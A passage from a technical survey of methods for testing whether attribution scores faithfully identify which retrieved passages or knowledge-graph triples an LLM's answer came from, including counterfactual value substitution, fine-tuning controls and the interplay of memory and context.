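| The word "Lund" in sentence 2 | None | Part of 1 |

In this prompt, removing a sentence and removing an edge are the same operation, so their scores must be equal. A node differs from a sentence only in that it groups several facts. If nodes still gave better explanations, the grouping would be the reason, and a text method could group facts the same way by removing all the sentences about one entity.

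A separate experiment could then compare the original passage with the extracted graph to find out what extraction adds or loses. The two should go into different prompts. *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (2026) found that graph facts tended to restate the passages retrieved alongside them, so if both were in the same prompt, removing a fact from one might not change the answer because the model could still use the other copy.

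The reference should not depend on resemblance to the answer. *GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses structured queries on Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph, to find both the answer to a question and the path that supports it. It then alters each graph to make several versions, including one with a necessary edge cut and one with extra, highly connected entities that don't support the answer. The set has 4,028 questions with five versions each. The cut edge would give an explanation method a definite target, and the extra entities would expose a method that relies only on the number of edges.

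However, a supporting path does not prove that the model used it. When Pham and colleagues cut the necessary edge, their generator chose the correct option, "insufficient information", in only 55.41% of cases. A fair test of faithfulness would have to check separately whether cutting the edge changes the studied model's answer.

Some models may be able to answer without the context, since Goldilocks and Sherlock Holmes appear in many other texts. Terrenzi and colleagues first asked their questions without retrieval and excluded the five out of 30 that the model answered correctly. The same step would be easy to add here.

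The experiment would also need random removals as a control, as in the study's tests of agents. The study also tested a simpler GraphRAG system, which puts the retrieved graph material into a single prompt. Removing random entities changed 53% of that system's answers, although accuracy barely changed. Each run retrieved its evidence again, so some of the changes probably came from new context. XGRAG keeps the retrieved subgraph fixed, so it should be more stable, but without random removals or repeated runs it is unclear by how much.

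How evidence is removed could matter as much as which unit is removed. In the same simple system, deleting the entities it had retrieved but not cited changed 28% of the answers. Leaving those entities in the graph but blocking access to their text and descriptions changed 72%, possibly because retrieval replaced the deleted entities with others, while the blocked ones kept their places. An experiment that deletes graph nodes but masks text, or the reverse, would therefore mix the effect of the removal method with the effect of the unit.

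A direct comparison could calculate confidence intervals as Pham and colleagues do, by resampling whole questions and keeping all five versions of each together, because results for the same question are not independent. With data like that of Li and colleagues, it would be safer to resample whole documents, since questions about one story draw on the same graph. Thirteen documents would then be too few to detect a difference of 0.08 reliably unless it was very consistent across stories.

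## Tests in which the source of the answer is known

Experimenters can know the source of an answer by controlling what the passages state or what the model has learned. They can then check an explanation against that source instead of judging it by its resemblance to the answer. Two studies from 2026 did this, one by putting false values into the passages and the other by training models on some of the facts beforehand.

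### Replacing a value in the passages

In their method, counterfactual value substitution, Abbas and colleagues ask the model a question and find a number, often a year, that appears in both its answer and the retrieved passages. They then replace it with a false number throughout the passages and ask again. The claim came from the context if the model now gives the false number, and from parametric memory if it repeats the original, which the passages no longer contain. They discard a case if the new answer gives neither number, or if the question itself contains the original one.

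When the passages about the first iPhone were changed to give its release year as 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered that the phone came out on June 29, 1967. When the passages gave 1952 as the year of the film *Smokey and the Bandit*, the same model still answered 1977 and cited those passages.

They tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model received 800 factual questions with five passages per question, and 417 to 498 cases per model gave a clear result. Memory was the source of 1.2% of the claims for the smallest Qwen model, 13.3% for the largest and 15.7% for Llama. Wallat and colleagues reported a much higher figure of up to 57%, but Abbas and colleagues point out that it came from a condition designed to provoke post-rationalisation.

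### How reliable the labels are

An early version of the test changed the text of the passages but not their titles. A passage could give the year 2029 under the title "2016 Summer Olympics", and a model that read 2016 in the title would seem to have remembered it. In 31% to 95% of the cases first attributed to memory, the true value was still visible in a title or the question. Correcting this lowered the rate of answers attributed to memory for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

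The rate also depends on how implausible the new value is. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the false year was two to five years off, 8.2% when it was 18 to 40 years off, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. A model that rejects an implausible date may have read the passage carefully, so the test partly measures resistance to implausible evidence.

In about a quarter of the largest Qwen model's cases, the answer gave the false value from the edited passages but also included the true one and a warning that the source looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as contextual because they report what the passages state. Excluding them would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Three annotators labelled 116 of this model's answers, and their majority label matched the automatic one 83% of the time. In 15 of the 20 disagreements, the answer followed the passage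 but also disputed it.

### Whether removal scores separate the two sources

Abbas and colleagues then used these labels to test whether attribution scores can show if a claim came from memory or from the context. They measured this by AUROC (also called AUC), where guessing gives 0.5.

| What the method removes | Part of the answer scored | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One passage at a time (leave-one-out) | Whole claim | 0.541–0.667 across six models |
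| Random parts of the context (ContextCite) | Whole claim | 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B |
| All passages | Whole claim | 0.67 and 0.70 on average, for two methods |
| All passages | Disputed token | 0.79 on average |

ContextCite did no better than guessing, even with 64 random removals per claim. Leave-one-out scored 0.541 on the same claims. Abbas and colleagues explain that removing a passage withdraws support from every possible value, while editing it makes the model choose between two values. If other passages or the model's memory can supply the value, removing a passage has little effect, even if the model took the value from the removed passage.

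The last two rows of the table use the same removal, so the improvement from about 0.70 to 0.79 comes entirely from the choice of answer span. A claim has roughly a dozen tokens, and usually only one of them carries the disputed value, so scoring the whole claim dilutes the effect of the removal on that token. This result favours short answer spans, but it doesn't show whether the investigator should remove words, sentences or documents.

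The advantage of a short span was statistically significant on only three of the six models, and the method must be told which token is in dispute. When Abbas and colleagues instead scored every number in an answer and kept the most suspicious one, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

### Knowing a fact and using a passage

The same experiment shows why an answer can stay the same when passages are removed, even if the model follows them when they are present. Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value for 220 of 425 claims. A flip test that removed the whole context would give the context a score of zero for all 220. But when the passages contained a false value, the model followed them in 191 of these cases.

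A low removal score is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored a passage. The edit doesn't resolve this either, because it only tests cases where the model's memory and the passages disagree. In ordinary retrieval they usually agree, and either source may then be enough to produce the answer.

In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) built a test without conflicting facts. They first checked whether a model could name an entity from a Wikipedia passage without seeing the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, so that the model could only get it from memory. If it couldn't, they left the name in.

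They then trained simple classifiers to identify an answer's source from the model's internal states. These classifiers reached an F1 score of up to 0.96, averaged over the two sources, while classifiers given only the text reached 0.65 to 0.67. When both memory and the passage could supply the answer, the main classifier attributed 87% of answers to the passage. This is the same share as 191 out of 220, but the tests differ and the match may be a coincidence.

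These classifiers need access to the model's internals. They also identify only whether an answer came from memory or context, so they can't replace a score for each passage or sentence.

### Training models on some of the facts

Trinh and colleagues controlled what three models learned by fine-tuning them on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They wrote 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each accompanied by six passages in random order, three from the training texts and three from texts left out of the fine-tuning. When the models answered without passages, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 42.2% to 76.6% and that of Qwen3-8B from 53.8% to 96.8%, so both had learned much of the material.

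They first tested on the original models whether each attribution method ranks useful passages highest. If *A* is the share of questions answered correctly and *k* is the number of top-ranked passages, then

sufficiency = [*A*(only the top *k*) − *A*(no context)] / [*A*(full context) − *A*(no context)]

necessity = [*A*(full context) − *A*(without the top *k*)] / [*A*(full context) − *A*(no context)].

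A sufficiency of 1 means the top passages alone give the full benefit of the context. A necessity of 1 means the whole benefit disappears without them. The combined score is the square root of the product of the two, so a method needs high values on both to score well.

Rank consistency compares a method's ranking of the passages for the original model with its ranking for the fine-tuned model. Half of the score depends on whether the same passage comes first, a quarter on the overlap between the top two, an eighth on the overlap between the top three, and so on. Trinh and colleagues argue that a faithful method should give similar rankings, because a passage that supports the answer still does so after the model has learned its contents.

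The table gives the combined scores for the single top-ranked passage, followed by the rank consistency.

| Method | Combined, Llama 3 8B | Combined, Qwen3-8B | Combined, Qwen3-32B | Consistency, Llama 3 8B | Consistency, Qwen3-8B | Consistency, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
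| AttriBoT | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

TracLLM was the best at finding a useful passage. On Qwen3-32B, the passage it ranked first gave 86% of the benefit of the context by itself, but removing that passage reduced the benefit by only 25%. The other passages probably contained much of the same information, since the selection step had picked all six for their relevance to the question.

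The Llama results may depend on very few questions. For every method except TokenShapley, all the sufficiency and necessity values are multiples of one eighth, apart from rounding. This would happen if the full context had helped the model answer only eight more questions correctly, and one question could then change a score by 0.125.

The consistency values are low. Two unrelated rankings of six passages would average about 0.32 on this measure, so AttriBoT and TracLLM were barely above chance on the two smaller models. Learned facts may not be the only cause of the low consistency, because if the original and fine-tuned models answered a question differently, the two rankings explained different answers. Fine-tuning a model on unrelated texts would show how much the rankings change when the model has learned nothing relevant.

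ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which all use the probability of the response, generally gave lower scores after fine-tuning. TokenShapley's scores, which come from comparing the model's internal representations of tokens, changed only slightly.

### Why the source-separation test gave chance results

Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to tell which passages came from the training texts. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, they attributed a passage to the held-out texts if it received at least an equal share of the total positive score, and to the training texts otherwise. For ContextCite and TracLLM, they also took into account how well the model could answer without context. All the methods were right about half of the time, as guessing would be. The best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley on Llama 3 8B.

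This result is weaker evidence against removal than it seems. The test used only questions that the fine-tuned model, but not the original model, answered correctly without context. The fine-tuned model therefore needed none of the passages, whether or not they came from the held-out texts, and removing any of them should have had little effect. Even an accurate removal score could easily give a result near chance. The labels also record which collection a passage came from, not whether the model used it.

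### What a low score means

Trinh and colleagues treat a low score for a supporting passage as an error. In their example, a passage correctly states that a command works in version 1 of pandas, a programming library. It supports the answer but gets a low score because the model can produce this fact without the passage. A system that discards low-scoring passages could lose the evidence a reader needs to check the answer.

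Others treat the score as a correct measure of something else, namely whether the output would have changed without the passage. On this view, fine-tuning a model on a fact should lower the score of a passage that states it, because the model can then answer without the passage. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) uses leave-one-out effects as the "ground-truth causal importance" of documents. It asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would alter its decision most, and the model's answer matched the document with the largest measured effect on only 26% of 200 questions.

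The dispute is largely about what a score should measure. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, draw a distinction much like the earlier one between corroborative and contributive attribution. The ranking that Trinh and colleagues want to preserve depends mainly on support, which an investigator can check by comparing the passage with the claim. A low removal score is correct for someone who wants to know what would happen if a document were missing.

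Replacing a fact in a document tests whether an error there would change the answer. Suppose a model still answers "Berlin" after an investigator removes the document that names the capital of Germany, but answers "Hamburg" when the investigator changes the document to name Hamburg. The document's removal score is zero, even though the false version changes the answer. Someone worried about outdated or planted documents needs the replacement test, because removing the original, correct document would not reveal this effect.

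Removal scores can also be unreliable when the planted text is in the context. In *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), ContextCite identified planted passages with accuracy below 0.77, and AttriBoT did worse, with accuracy below 0.70.

### When the model already knows a triple

Knowledge graphs contain many facts that a model may have learned in training. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, compared answers with and without access to a graph. Both researchers work for the company behind the graph database they used. On medical exam questions, a public biomedical graph changed accuracy by at most 3.4 percentage points. On questions about invented drugs and diseases, the graph raised accuracy from about 22%, close to chance, to nearly 100%.

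A third test combined both kinds of fact. All four models answered every question about 24 textbook facts correctly without the graph, so the graph added nothing. On invented facts, it added 68 to 78 points. These experiments gave the model access to all of the graph or none of it, so they did not measure the effect of single triples. But if the whole graph makes no difference to an answer, removing one triple from it probably won't either.

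Memory can also hide one link of a chain. Suppose someone asks in which country the designer of the Varn Bridge grew up, and the graph contains these triples:

- (Ida Lund, designed, Varn Bridge)
- (Ida Lund, grew up in, Bergen)
- (Bergen, located in, Norway)

Removing the third triple would probably not change the answer, because most models learned where Bergen is during training. The triple's edge would then get a score near zero, even though the answer depends on that fact. Removing the node Bergen would also delete the second triple, which the model could not have learned in training, so the node could get a high score.

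A model may guess the correct answer even when the facts are invented. It could suggest Norway because "Ida Lund" sounds Scandinavian. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru found a similar effect with 13 drugs approved in 2026, after most of their models had finished training. Without the graph, the models matched conditions to the right drugs about 84% of the time, largely because parts of a drug's name indicate what it treats.

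The instructions in the prompt also affect how far a model's memory can replace a missing triple. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) tested six models on 125 questions about Wikidata. With no facts in the prompt, the models scored 0.299 on F1 when they could use their own knowledge, but 0.035 when told to use only the facts provided. Removing the same triple could therefore have a large effect under the strict instruction and almost none under the permissive one. To explain a working system, an investigator should keep its instructions unchanged during the test. Canedo retracted an earlier finding that graph facts harmed answers to harder questions, because the prompts with and without the graph had used different instructions.

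In another test, Canedo replaced each question's subgraph with one from an unrelated question and let the models use their own knowledge. F1 was 0.551 on questions the models could answer without a graph and 0.006 on the rest. Average accuracy after a removal therefore depends heavily on how many of the test questions the model can answer from memory.

Researchers have also substituted values in triples. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) gave models false versions of facts they had learned, such as that Elvis Presley was a citizen of Japan, to test whether they answered from the prompt or from memory. Pham and colleagues replaced the answer entity throughout a subgraph, for example changing the euro to the French franc. A system that always used the graph chose the right option for 60.9% of the intact graphs, but the replacement for only 42.4% of the altered ones.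 Memory may explain part of the difference, but the test did not separate out questions the model could already answer without the graph.

Their graphs with a missing edge have a flaw similar to that of the unedited titles. About 99% of them contain the words "Unknown entity", which could alert a model to the missing fact. The experiment also scores only the answers, not whether an explanation method ranks the altered or missing triple first.

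No published experiment seems to have checked removal scores for nodes, edges or triples against a known source, but suitable materials exist. *SynthWorlds* (2025) uses facts from a knowledge graph to create two matching sets of documents, one with real entities and one with invented names. A researcher could remove the same triple from both versions of the graph. If the answer changed only in the invented version, the model probably used its memory in place of the missing triple in the real one.

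Training a model on a small artificial graph would give even more control. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) did this, then changed one relation in the prompt and tested whether the model could combine the changed relation with the facts it had learned. The same setup could measure how much the answer changes when each edge is removed and how much it changes when the edge is redirected to a different entity. Removal alone would wrongly make an edge look unused if removing it had a small effect but redirecting it had a large one.
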